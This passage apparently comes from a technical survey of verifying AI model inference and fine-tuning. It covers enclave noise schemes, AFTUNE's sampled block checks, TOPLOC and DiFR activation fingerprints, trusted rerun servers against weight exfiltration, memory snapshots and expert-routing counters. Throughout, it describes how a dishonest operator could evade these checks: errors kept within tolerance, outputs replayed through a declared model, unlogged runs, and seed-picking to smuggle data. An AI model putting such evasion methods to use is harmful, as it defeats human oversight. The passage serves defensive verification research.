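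The mathematical guarantee is weaker than that result suggests because it covers only one transfer to the GPU, while the enclave sends data for several operations in every layer and for every token of the answer. Over N transfers, the privacy bound loosens by a factor of √N, so 10,000 transfers loosen it a hundredfold. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge this and say that covering all transfers would require an overwhelming amount of noise. Large noise also causes rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Their case for privacy therefore depends mainly on the failure of the attacks they tried.

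Preparing the noise also takes a lot of computation, because each z should be used only once and computing Wz takes as much work as running the layer itself. The enclave can do this in quiet periods, but a busy chatbot may not have any. Xie, Ren and Sun (2020) object in *Customizing Trusted AI Accelerators for Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that the Slalom paper reports neither the time this preparation takes nor the total delay for a user. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found security weaknesses in some systems that precompute their noise.

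For a verifier, the lack of a check on the GPU's calculations matters more than the noise. Batan Arachchige and colleagues assume that the GPU calculates as specified, which they consider realistic because companies care about their reputation. A verifier who could assume this wouldn't need most of these mechanisms. Freivalds' test could provide the missing check, but it would have to allow for floating-point rounding errors.

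### AFTUNE records first and checks later

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that avoids the constant traffic by letting the GPU run as usual and checking samples of its work afterwards. It is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune and run a proprietary model. The company might serve a cheaper model, skip some of the training or insert a backdoor, and the customer can't inspect the weights. In the terms used here, the company is the operator and the customer is the verifier.

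Before any contract, the operator publishes a hash of the base model. It then groups consecutive layers into blocks. An 80-layer model with four layers per block has 20 blocks and 21 boundaries, counting the input to the first block and the output of the last. While the model processes a request, the operator stores the activations at each boundary and sends the verifier a separate hash for each boundary.

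Later, the verifier chooses a block to check. A CPU enclave on the operator's premises loads that block's weights, recorded input and recorded output, and confirms that they match the hashes. It then runs the block's layers on the input and compares the result with the recorded output. The verifier learns only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret. The enclave needs room for only one block at a time, so a platform with 16 GB of enclave memory can check a model too large to fit in that memory.

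The verifier can rely on hashes that the suspected operator computes because each block's output is the next block's input, and a single hash covers both. An operator who falsifies the activations at one boundary must also falsify those at the next, or leave a block whose output doesn't follow from its input. The chain begins with the prompt, which the verifier knows, and every block's weights must match a hash that the operator has already published.

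AFTUNE checks fine-tuning in the same way. The operator also records gradients at the boundaries and, every few steps, the weights and the state of the training algorithm. A block then covers a few layers over a few training steps.

The recorded activations are the residual stream between layers, so the enclave could run a secret probe on any block that passes the check and release only the score. To cover all traffic, it could run the probe on every recorded activation after checking the hash, and recompute only a sample. Jin and colleagues tested neither approach, but both would use data that their system already stores.

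### Block size, storage and speed

Hashing takes up most of the extra time in training. To speed it up, the GPU splits each table of activations into pieces, hashes them in parallel and passes the results to the CPU, which combines them into one hash. Larger blocks mean fewer boundaries to hash and store, but each check takes longer. The tests used Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and gave these results for single requests:

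| Model | Layers per block | Time per request | Added by recording | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 389 ms | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 372 ms | 9% | 2.09 MB | 8.3 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 355 ms | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 391 ms | 15% | 3.16 MB | 17.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 386 ms | 14% | 1.73 MB | 20.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 363 ms | 7% | 0.88 MB | 27.0 s |

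Checking is slower than the original run. For Llama, the times fit a fixed overhead of about 4 seconds, presumably for starting the enclave and loading data, plus 2 seconds per layer. Checking a four-layer block takes 37 times as long as the whole request took without recording. But if the verifier checks one block per thousand requests, it uses 12.5 seconds of CPU time for every 341 seconds of GPU time. Several enclaves can also check different blocks at once.

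The storage figures are small partly because the test requests were short, probably a few dozen tokens each judging by the figures. At the earlier example's 10,000 tokens per second, 21 boundaries would produce about 300 TB a day. The table's figures assume that the operator hashes every boundary but stores only every fourth and recomputes the others on request, which would reduce the example to about 85 TB a day. The recomputed activations must match the original hashes, so the operator's software must give bit-identical results each time.

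Recording slowed fine-tuning more, by 11 to 28% for Qwen3-14B and by 18 to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the block size. With medium-sized blocks, Llama produced 146 GB of records in 76 seconds. These figures are for a simple training algorithm. AdamW, which is more often used for large models, keeps extra data for each weight and raised Llama's overhead from 21% to 33%. Training entirely in a CPU enclave instead is far slower, and took 31 times as long for a small image model.

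### How close is close enough

The enclave's CPU and the operator's GPU round their sums differently, so an honest result never matches exactly. AFTUNE accepts a block if

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where y is the recorded output, ŷ is the enclave's result, the bars denote the length of a vector and τ is a tolerance that depends on the number format. The tolerance gives a dishonest operator some room. It could add a small, carefully chosen error at each boundary, every one of them within τ, that together change the model's answer.

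Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest errors that would do this. With bfloat16, the two-byte format that many language models use, these were often close to or below the ordinary rounding error. No value of τ could then separate honest work from an attack. With float32, which uses four bytes, rounding errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, and every attack they found required errors well above that level. They conclude that checks on inference need at least float32.

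This weakens the favourable overhead figures. Jin and colleagues say they used bfloat16 unless otherwise stated, and they state no other format for the timings of single requests. The measured 4 to 15% therefore apparently excludes the effects of switching to float32, which doubles the size of the weights and stored activations and slows the matrix multiplications. Jin and colleagues also note that finding the right errors takes an optimization for each request, which an operator could hardly finish while the user waits, but they don't count this as a security guarantee. For training, bfloat16 appears sufficient, because the weight changes needed to plant a backdoor were far larger than rounding errors.

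### How many blocks to check

Suppose the operator has committed to N blocks and falsified k of them, a fraction f = k/N. The verifier then picks m different blocks at random. The first is honest with probability (N − k)/N. If it is, N − 1 blocks remain, of which N − k − 1 are honest, and so on. The operator escapes only if all m are honest, which has the probability

(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

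No factor is larger than 1 − f, so

chance of catching the operator ≥ 1 − (1 − f)^m

With 1,000 blocks of which 100 are false, ten checks catch the operator about 65% of the time. For large N, the number of checks depends on the fraction that is false and hardly at all on the total:

| Share of blocks falsified | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
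| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The operator can lower f and still achieve its aim. If it answers 1% of requests with a different model and records that model's activations, every block of those requests is false, so f is 1%. It could also run the declared model on those requests, record that model's activations truthfully for 19 of the 20 blocks, and falsify only the block where the record has to switch to the other model's output. Then only one block in 2,000 is false, and a 95% chance of catching one takes about 6,000 checks. This does not save money, because the operator has to run two models for each falsified request, but it would suit an operator that wants to hide what its model does.

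In the tests that Jin and colleagues report, using smaller blocks made cheating easier to detect. When an operator replaced the whole model during a single group of training steps, checking 20% of blocks detected the replacement 87% of the time with four layers per block and 98% with two. But halving the size of the blocks doubles their number, so checking the same 20% meant about twice as many checks. If an operator falsifies a single block, the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked, whatever their size.

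A verifier who knows what kind of cheating to expect can do better than random sampling. For instance, poisoned training data enter at the first block of layers. Jin and colleagues consider an earlier backdoor attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 of these first blocks. Checking 10% of the first blocks would catch the attack about 90% of the time.

As with any commitment, the verifier must choose which blocks to check only after it has received the hashes. If it starts checking during training, the operator can see how often the enclave runs, and perhaps which blocks it loads, and can then falsify other blocks.

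### Declared weights and undeclared runs

Both schemes bind the computation to the declared weights. In Slalom, the enclave holds secret vectors derived from the declared weights, so products computed with other weights fail the test. The enclave can also issue a public commitment to the model with each answer. AFTUNE gives the same assurance for the blocks it checks and makes cheating on the others risky. Both schemes require the verifier to trust the CPU enclave but not the accelerator.

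Neither scheme stops the earlier trick of answering users with a retrained model and taking the activations from the declared one. If the operator feeds the retrained model's answer through the declared model, the activations pass every check. Chatbots usually choose each token at random, so the declared model can't be expected to reproduce the same text. The verifier would have to test whether that model was likely to choose those tokens.

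Neither scheme provides completeness when the verifier doesn't choose the inputs. An operator can hide a user's request from a regulator by running it without recording anything, because nothing restricts what else the accelerator runs. Tramèr and Boneh count it as an advantage that other programs can use the GPU while the enclave is busy. In their tests, the GPU was free at least 90% of the time.

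## Compressed activations checked by recomputation: TOPLOC and DiFR

At 10,000 tokens per second, an operator using AFTUNE would have to store 85 to 300 TB of activations a day in case the verifier asks for a block. If the verifier has a trusted server that holds the model's weights, the operator can instead export a fingerprint of only a few bytes per token. The trusted server runs the model again on the same text, computes the fingerprint from its own activations and compares it with the operator's.

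Two teams developed this method for customers of inference providers, companies that charge to run open-weight models and could save money by serving a cheaper version without telling them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) records the largest values in an activation vector. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) records a few random combinations of all the vector's values, and also tests a version that exports no activations.

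The second run takes less GPU time because the text already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens in one pass instead of fetching the weights from HBM again for each token. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this increases throughput to three to five times that of the first run.

### Why honest machines disagree

A cryptographic hash would be the obvious fingerprint, but it works only if two runs agree to the last bit, and honest runs seldom do. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. In bfloat16, for example,

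(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

because the format has no 257 and the processor rounds it to 256. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which changes as users come and go. It also depends on the GPU type, the kernels, the Nvidia software version and the number of GPUs that share a layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' tokens can affect which experts process a given token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next token.

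Special kernels that always add in the same order can eliminate most of this variation on fixed hardware and software, and a verifier could then require an exact match. In a fleet with mixed hardware or software, the verifier has to allow small errors in the fingerprints while still detecting large ones.

### TOPLOC: the largest values

Rounding errors matter most when large numbers nearly cancel and leave a small remainder, so large activations are more reproducible than small ones. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. Ong and colleagues compared the exponents of activations from two runs of Llama 3.1 8B at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponents matched for 91.5% of all 4,096 values in the activation vector and for 99.5% of the 128 largest.

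TOPLOC keeps only those 128 values from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Storing each value with its position would take six bytes. Ong and colleagues instead find a polynomial that passes through all the points and store its coefficients, which takes two bytes per value.

A case with two values shows how this works. Let the largest activations be 5 at position 3 and 2 at position 7, and count modulo 11, so that every result wraps around to a number from 0 to 10. The line

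P(x) = 2x + 10 (mod 11)

passes through both points, since P(3) = 16 = 5 and P(7) = 24 = 2. The operator sends only the coefficients 2 and 10. The trusted server finds the positions of its own two largest values and looks up P there. If its second-largest value is at position 8 instead, it gets P(8) = 4, which has nothing to do with the activations and will rarely match.

The real fingerprint has 128 coefficients and a two-byte number for converting positions. It takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

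Ong and colleagues tested this on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The honest runs used A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs and three attention implementations.

| What the operator ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Declared model, on various GPUs and kernels | At most 28 |
| Declared model, secretly told to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Declared model, secretly told to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
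| Declared model, secretly told to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The limit of 38 separates all the honest runs from all the dishonest ones, so the paper reports no false positives or false negatives. However, the lack of false positives is partly because Ong and colleagues chose their limits after examining the honest runs in the table. They also found that 8-bit arithmetic differs only slightly from bfloat16 by this measure, and may be detectable only if both sides use the same hardware and attention kernel.

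With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, computing the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. If fingerprinting took as long per token on a server that produces 10,000 tokens per second, it would need 2.6 seconds of processing for each second of output, so the operator would have to spread the work over at least three processor cores.

### Activation-DiFR: a random projection

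Activation-DiFR uses every value in the vector. From a shared random seed, both sides generate the same matrix P with k rows and D columns, where D is the width of the model and k is much smaller. The rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. For an activation a, the operator sends

f = Pa

The trusted server computes f̂ = Pâ from its own activation â and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖.

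This distance is informative because the projection is linear, so f − f̂ = P(a − â). Call the difference between the two activations e. Each row of P measures how far e extends in one random direction. The squared length of e is the sum of its squares over D perpendicular directions, so a random direction captures 1/D of it on average, and k directions capture

‖Pe‖² ≈ (k/D) · ‖e‖²

Multiplying by D/k therefore estimates the full squared distance, with a typical relative error of √(2/k), which is 50% for k = 8 and 25% for k = 32. That is rough for a single token, but averaging over more tokens reduces the error. The error doesn't depend on D, so a wider model doesn't need a larger fingerprint. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) gives the general guarantee for a whole set of vectors.

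Karvonen and colleagues plot results for k = 2, 8 and 32, and count one byte per projected number. At a width of 8,192, a fingerprint with k = 8 is 2,048 times smaller than the full vector:

| Export from one layer | Per token | Per day at 10,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 16 KB | 14 TB |
| Projection, k = 32 | 32 bytes | 28 GB |
| Projection, k = 8 | 8 bytes | 6.9 GB |
| Projection, k = 2 | 2 bytes | 1.7 GB |

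The operator can also send fingerprints for only some of the tokens. The projection takes k × D multiplications, about 65,000 for k = 8, compared with about 70 billion to process one token with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Setting the threshold from honest runs

The verifier first has to measure how much honest machines differ. It runs the declared model on every kind of hardware and software it accepts, checks the results on the trusted server and averages the distances over batches of tokens. If it sorts the averages from 1,000 honest batches and sets the threshold at the 990th, about 1% of honest batches will raise a false alarm. A verifier that checks 10,000 batches a day would then get about 100 false alarms, so it would need larger batches or a second check before accusing anyone.

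The definition of an honest run is partly a choice. Karvonen and colleagues ran their tests with vLLM on one or four H200 or A100 GPUs, and with a second serving library from Hugging Face. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the Hugging Face library caused differences about as large as those from deliberately storing the attention keys and values in 8 bits. They excluded those runs from the set they treated as honest. A verifier who included them would also have to tolerate the 8-bit shortcut.

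The tests used 2,000 prompts and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Success is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The figures below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, and use a stricter version of AUC on the same scale, which considers only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms.

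| Undeclared change | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Attention keys and values stored in 8 bits | 0.571 | 0.998 | 0.587 | 1.000 |
| Sampling temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Wrong random seed | 0.507 | 0.506 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

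The paper's headline AUC, above 0.999 from two tokens, is the ordinary version of the measure. Under the stricter version, detecting 4-bit weights with near certainty still takes only four tokens.

Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC's encoding. To detect the 8-bit keys and values with an AUC of 0.999, it needed 0.31 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with TOPLOC's 0.63. When A100s served Qwen3-30B-A3B and H200s ran the check, the figures rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes. Differences between GPU types thus increased the fingerprint's size far more than the choice of encoding did.

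### Checking the tokens alone

The last two rows of the table show a basic weakness of activation fingerprints, which is that they don't verify how the text was produced. Temperature and seed affect only how the software picks a token after the model has done its calculations, so the activations are correct for whatever text the operator supplies. An operator can therefore get valid fingerprints by feeding a retrained model's answer through the declared model, as described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues describe such fingerprints as proof that someone could reconstruct the activations, which doesn't prove that the model generated the text.

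Token-DiFR tests the choice of tokens. Programs like vLLM pick a token by giving each candidate i a total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise. The candidate with the highest total wins. If the trusted server has the random seed, it can generate the same noise and compute which token should have won. Its measure of suspicion is how far the operator's token falls short of that winner. Say the server's best candidate has a total of 5.20. An honest operator's rounding errors might tip the choice to a token with 5.18, a shortfall of 0.02. A token with a total of 2.10 would be hard to explain.

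More than 98% of tokens typically match exactly between honest machines, so the operator has little freedom to choose different ones. Token-DiFR connects the declared model to the answer the user received, a test that Slalom and AFTUNE lacked. The operator only has to record the seed. However, matching tokens reveal little about small errors in the calculation, so the verifier needs hundreds or thousands of them. The verifier can check a single short answer with activation fingerprints, but usually checks a batch of many with Token-DiFR.

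It failed to detect the changed temperature only in the setting shown in the table. It detected the change on the two smaller models, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B when both sides used the same hardware and software, after a few thousand tokens.

Without the seed, a verifier can still measure the probability that the declared model assigns to the operator's tokens. This check needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect some changes, such as rounded weights, and an operator can fool it. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a model with 4-bit weights until its tokens were as probable on average as those of the original. The check then did little better than guessing.

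The DiFR paper also tested Token-DiFR on five commercial services for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. The tests used a temperature of zero, which removes the random noise and the need for a seed. Groq and SiliconFlow gave results consistent with the number formats they advertise. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. The verifier can therefore infer from a mismatch that the operator ran something other than the declared setup, but not whether the operator meant to deceive.

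### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

The operator's own software computes the fingerprint. A provider that wants to save money gains nothing from faking it, since a valid fingerprint requires running the declared model anyway. But this is little deterrent to an operator with other motives, such as a state that wants to hide what its model does and can afford one run for the fingerprint and another for the hidden work. Token-DiFR addresses this weakness only for answers that reach the trusted server.

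Both methods may also miss small changes to the model. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning or minor prompt edits are much harder to detect than the substitutions they tested. Karvonen and colleagues tested rounded weights and sampling errors, but no fine-tuned model. A regulator might worry about light fine-tuning that makes a model more compliant, and it's unclear how many tokens either method would need to detect it.

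Ong and colleagues doubt that an operator could train a smaller model to imitate the last layer's activations, because that model would have to be about as capable as the original. But if the activations are projected with the same P every time, the imitator would need to predict only k numbers. Generating P from a new seed for each request would probably prevent that shortcut.

The checks also require the weights, the full text and, for Token-DiFR, the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, points out that customers of closed models have none of these. It proposes that the provider instead publish a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the answer, without revealing the weights, hidden instructions or activations. Generating a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has yet to prove that this version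 of the system reveals nothing. By default, the system also tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. For now, a trusted server with access to the weights is far more practical for large models.

Fingerprints may also reveal the text to anyone else who has the weights. With one fingerprint per token, an attacker could probably recover the text one token at a time, using the same search that works on full activations, because eight bytes should be enough to tell 100,000 candidate tokens apart. With one fingerprint per 32 tokens, the attacker would have to guess all 32 at once, which is much harder. An operator should therefore encrypt fingerprints so that only the verifier can read them.

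### Fingerprints and probes

A fingerprint that can identify a model is of little use for interpretability. DiFR keeps eight random combinations of 8,192 values, which cover about 0.1% of the possible directions, and a probe for bioweapons requests will almost certainly depend on others. TOPLOC keeps more values, but only from the last layer, and probes often work best on a middle layer.

The trusted server can make up for this because it runs the whole model. For every request it checks, it has its own activations from all layers, which differ from the operator's only by rounding errors if the operator was honest. It can apply any number of secret probes to these activations and use the exported fingerprint to confirm that the two runs agree.

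That leaves the requests the server doesn't check. The operator might cover them by exporting a probe score for each request in the same way as a fingerprint. For a linear probe, the vector w could simply be an extra row of P. The trusted server would recompute the score for a random sample of requests, and the honest difference between the two scores would be

|w·a − w·â| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖a − â‖

The verifier could again set a tolerance based on honest runs. Random checks would then catch falsified scores at the same rates as they catch falsified blocks in AFTUNE.

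This is an inference from the mathematics, and neither Ong and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested it. Rounding errors could flip an alarm when a score is close to the probe's threshold. The operator's software would also need w to compute the score, so only an enclave could keep w secret. Without an enclave, a verifier might use a probe the operator knows on all traffic and reserve its secret probes for the sample.

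### What the trusted server needs

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe the conditions such a server has to meet. They want to stop a hacker who controls an AI company's inference servers from smuggling out the weights in ordinary answers. A separate server reruns a random sample of the answers and flags tokens that the model shouldn't have chosen. In their tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. They estimate that this would lengthen a one-day theft to more than 200 days.

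The trusted server must run its checking code correctly even if the attacker controls everything else. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the code simple and rarely changing it, running it in an enclave, or using several servers run by independent teams. Speed matters less for this server than for the main servers. If it checks 1% of the traffic, and checking a token takes a fifth to a third of the computation needed to generate it, it needs roughly 0.2 to 0.3% of the operator's computing capacity. Long prompts raise this figure because processing a prompt takes as much computation during checking as it did originally.

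The server also holds a copy of the weights, so it could become a route for stealing them. It only needs to output a verdict, so the operator could limit its outgoing traffic to a few bytes per check. That limit may make the arrangement acceptable to an operator who would never hand its weights to a regulator. The server could stay in a sealed facility on the operator's premises.

The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, and it must not control the random seeds used for generation. If it controlled the seeds, it could try many and keep one whose unaltered output happens to carry its message, and every token would pass. The server also needs the exact rules for picking tokens. Rinberg and colleagues note that Ollama, a program for running models, draws no random number when only one candidate remains. A checker that draws one anyway would use the wrong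 random numbers from that point on. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject, requires the operator to record how it chose each token. Many services use speculative decoding, but neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested it.

The hardest condition to meet is a complete and accurate log of all inputs, outputs and seeds. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, a gateway separate from the inference server writes the log, and no answer may leave the data center without a matching request. A trusted device can sign hashes of the entries, and other systems can keep copies, so nobody can alter the log undetected.

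This works against a hacker because the company controls the gateway and wants an honest log. If the company itself is under suspicion, it could leave a conversation out of the log or route it around the gateway, so that the conversation never reaches the trusted server. The verifier would then need its own evidence of what the accelerators were doing, from equipment that the company's software can't control.

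## Reading accelerator memory and counters through a second device

A second device in the same server could read the accelerator's memory without going through the software that runs the model. It would use direct memory access (DMA), in which one device reads another's memory over the PCIe bus without involving the CPU. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a verifier could adapt the network card, an extra card in a free PCIe slot, or the module that manages the server. Nobody appears to have published a test of reading activations this way, but Nvidia GPUs already support the kind of transfer it needs.

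### How a GPU exposes its memory

Nvidia calls this kind of transfer GPUDirect RDMA. The devices on a PCIe bus share one range of addresses, and each device has its own windows within it. When another device reads an address in a GPU's window, the GPU returns the contents of the HBM mapped to that address. Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* lists its ConnectX and BlueField network cards among the devices that can do this. Nvidia also demonstrated the technique on one of its small embedded boards, which has no HBM, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure. So a verifier could probably design its own device to read a GPU's memory.

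Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes the steps. A program first passes on the address and size of the memory to be shared. Nvidia's driver then pins that memory, which keeps it in place and makes it reachable through the window. The driver returns a list of 64 KB pages, and the other device loads this list into its DMA engine and reads the pages. Pinning can take milliseconds, so programs usually leave memory pinned for later transfers.

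This procedure needs the workload's help, because the driver normally accepts a pinning request only from the process that owns the memory. An older method let anyone who had two secret tokens map the memory, but Nvidia has deprecated it. Reading the memory without the workload's help would require a different driver or different firmware. The driver also runs on the operator's host, so the operator can change what appears in the window.

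PCIe limits reads from an H100 to about 64 GB/s. Transfers are fastest when only PCIe switches lie between the GPU and the card reading it. Nvidia warns that reads through a CPU can be much slower on some processors, and that a route across two CPUs may not work reliably. The card should therefore share a PCIe switch with the GPU.

### Catching an activation in time

Suppose the server in the earlier example, which runs an 80-layer model at 10,000 tokens per second, works on 100 requests at once. It then runs 100 steps per second, which leaves 125 microseconds per layer. The residual stream for all 100 requests takes up 1.6 MB, which a reader at full PCIe speed can copy in about 26 microseconds.

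The reader is fast enough, but it receives no signal when each layer finishes. If it reads at arbitrary moments, about a fifth of its copies will contain parts of two layers. To capture every layer, it would have to read the table at least twice per layer. That would raise the traffic from 13 to at least 26 GB/s, or two-fifths of the link's outward capacity, and the model may need the same link to communicate with other servers.

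Nvidia guarantees a second device a consistent view of memory only around certain CPU calls, not while a kernel is running. With a CUDA graph, the CPU makes one such call for a whole step, so only the last layer's output would reliably be in the buffer afterwards.

The second device also has to find the table of activations in memory. The serving software decides where to put the table, and its rows belong to different users from moment to moment. The software could copy each layer's output into a fixed buffer, as IBM's vLLM plugin does, and give the second device the buffer's location. But the verifier would then depend on the operator's software to copy the real outputs, and the second device was supposed to avoid that dependence.

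Recomputation might later identify the layer and token that each captured row came from. A trusted server with the weights and the logged text could compute the residual stream for every token at every layer, then search for vectors that match the captured rows. Rows that match nothing would be evidence of tampering or undeclared work. The second device would need only a rough idea of where to look in memory. This combination is an inference from the two methods, and it would fail if the operator left the conversation out of the log.

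### False readings

An ordinary PCIe read carries no signature from the GPU. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify reads, because they pass through several components. For example, a modified switch could return prepared values. The driver could also point the window at a buffer of activations from the declared model while the GPU runs a different model for users.

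The three candidate devices differ in how easy they are to install and to tamper with. Operators can easily replace the server-management module, and the accelerator's speed doesn't depend on it. However, Petrie and Aarne consider its readings easier to falsify because it isn't on the main data path. The network card is on that path, at least for data that travel between servers. Operators can also use network cards from other manufacturers, as Amazon does with its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. An extra card is the simplest to add, since each NVL72 tray has eight slots for PCIe drives and some may be free, but it is also easy to unplug.

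### Why confidential mode blocks the reader

Confidential computing would protect the activations from tampering by the host, but it stops the verifier's device from reading them. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025) list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing, separately from the features that a later release might enable. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* adds that programs can't pass references to protected memory outside the trusted boundary.

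These restrictions exist because Nvidia means the mode to keep out anyone who controls the machine. A verifier's card sits on the same bus as the operator's devices, so when the mode is on, the GPU blocks both from reading the activations, and only software inside the protected virtual machine can export them. Turning the mode off lets the verifier's card read HBM, but it also lets the operator's devices read and overwrite the same memory.

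The GPU could instead authenticate the verifier's card and give only that card an encrypted connection, much as in trusted I/O. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia may have to allow some protected access like this anyway, so that confidential servers can exchange data efficiently. The virtual machine would presumably still decide which devices to admit. A regulator could require attestation that it has admitted the card, but the capture would then again depend on software the operator supplies.

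### Snapshots of memory

A verifier can avoid most of the timing problem if it doesn't need particular activations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network weights in memory, in a form an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so nobody could collect a large stock of untracked chips.

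Shavit designed snapshots to check training, but the hashed version that Petrie and Aarne describe could also work for a chatbot:

1. At a random moment, the hardware hashes all 80 GB of an H100's memory and stores the hash with the time.
2. The operator keeps a full copy of the contents.
3. The verifier later picks a snapshot. The operator hands over the copy and identifies the weights, the program, the conversations in progress and the working data.
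4. The verifier checks the copy against the hash and the weights against the declared model. It then reruns the conversations and compares the results with the working data.

Because the hash covers the whole memory, it also covers any undeclared model that was in use. The operator would have to reveal that model, fail to produce a matching copy of the memory, or claim that a large block of data is something else. If undeclared work takes up 1% of a chip's time, auditing 299 snapshots gives a 95% chance of catching it, by the same formula as AFTUNE's random checks. This assumes the operator can't predict the timing of a snapshot and clear the memory beforehand.

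A snapshot contains few of the activations that a verifier usually wants. It includes the residual stream only for the layer being computed, so for an 80-layer model, a given layer appears in about one snapshot in 80. The stored attention keys and values are much more complete, covering all layers of every conversation in progress. In Llama-3.3-70B, they are 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, a quarter of the width of the residual stream from which the model computes them. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, they take up about 330 MB, spread over the chips that share the model. The verifier could compare them with recomputed values and perhaps train probes on them.

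Conversations that end between snapshots may leave no data for the next snapshot to capture. If the hardware takes one snapshot a minute, it catches a ten-second answer one time in six. Snapshots can therefore show what kind of work a chip does, but they can't support a probe that has to examine every request.

Reading 80 GB over PCIe takes at least 1.25 seconds. The server in the example completes about 125 steps in that time, so different parts of the copy would come from different moments. This does not affect the weights of a deployed model, which stay the same, but training changes the weights after every step, so a slow copy could mix several versions. Firmware on the chip could pause the work and read the memory at HBM speed in about 27 milliseconds, if the hashing kept up.

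Storage is manageable. Taking one snapshot per day from each of 10,000 accelerators would produce 800 TB a day, and the operator could reduce this by storing only one copy of identical weights.

### Processors inside the memory

The HBM stacks themselves might eventually do the reading. They have little or no programmable computing ability today, but Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add processors that would take over certain calculations from the accelerator and reduce data movement. Petrie and Aarne think these processors would suit verification well because they could read the memory directly, take snapshots, and recheck a random sample of calculations and data transfers. All leading accelerators use HBM, so one design might work with many kinds of chip. The memory manufacturers are also independent of Nvidia, which would help a verifier who doesn't want to rely on the GPU's designer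 alone.

A processor in the stack would still have to work out which bytes are activations, and GPU caching would probably add another difficulty. The GPU keeps recently written data in an on-die cache, which easily holds the example's 1.6 MB table, and the next layer may overwrite the table before the GPU writes it to the stack. A PCIe read passes through the GPU and should return the newest value, but a processor in the stack could read an old one. Weights and most stored keys and values are too large for the cache, so this design looks better suited to snapshots than to live capture.

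### Counting the tokens each expert handles

Hardware counters yield far less data than memory, but some of that data depends on the activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer routes a token to experts based on the token's activation vector. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of tokens each expert handles to detect harmful requests. It is for regulators without access to users' prompts, the model's answers or its internal states.

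An expert with more tokens needs more GPU threads, so RouteScan infers each expert's token count from the threads that run it while the model reads the prompt. Lv and colleagues tested this by comparing 4,923 kernel launches with the software's own routing records for the OLMoE model, and all the points lay on a straight line.

OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so a prompt yields 1,024 counts. RouteScan divides each count by the layer's total, which removes most of the effect of the prompt's length. It then adds four statistics per layer that describe how widely the work is spread. One is based on the effective number of experts,

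exp(−Σ pₑ ln pₑ)

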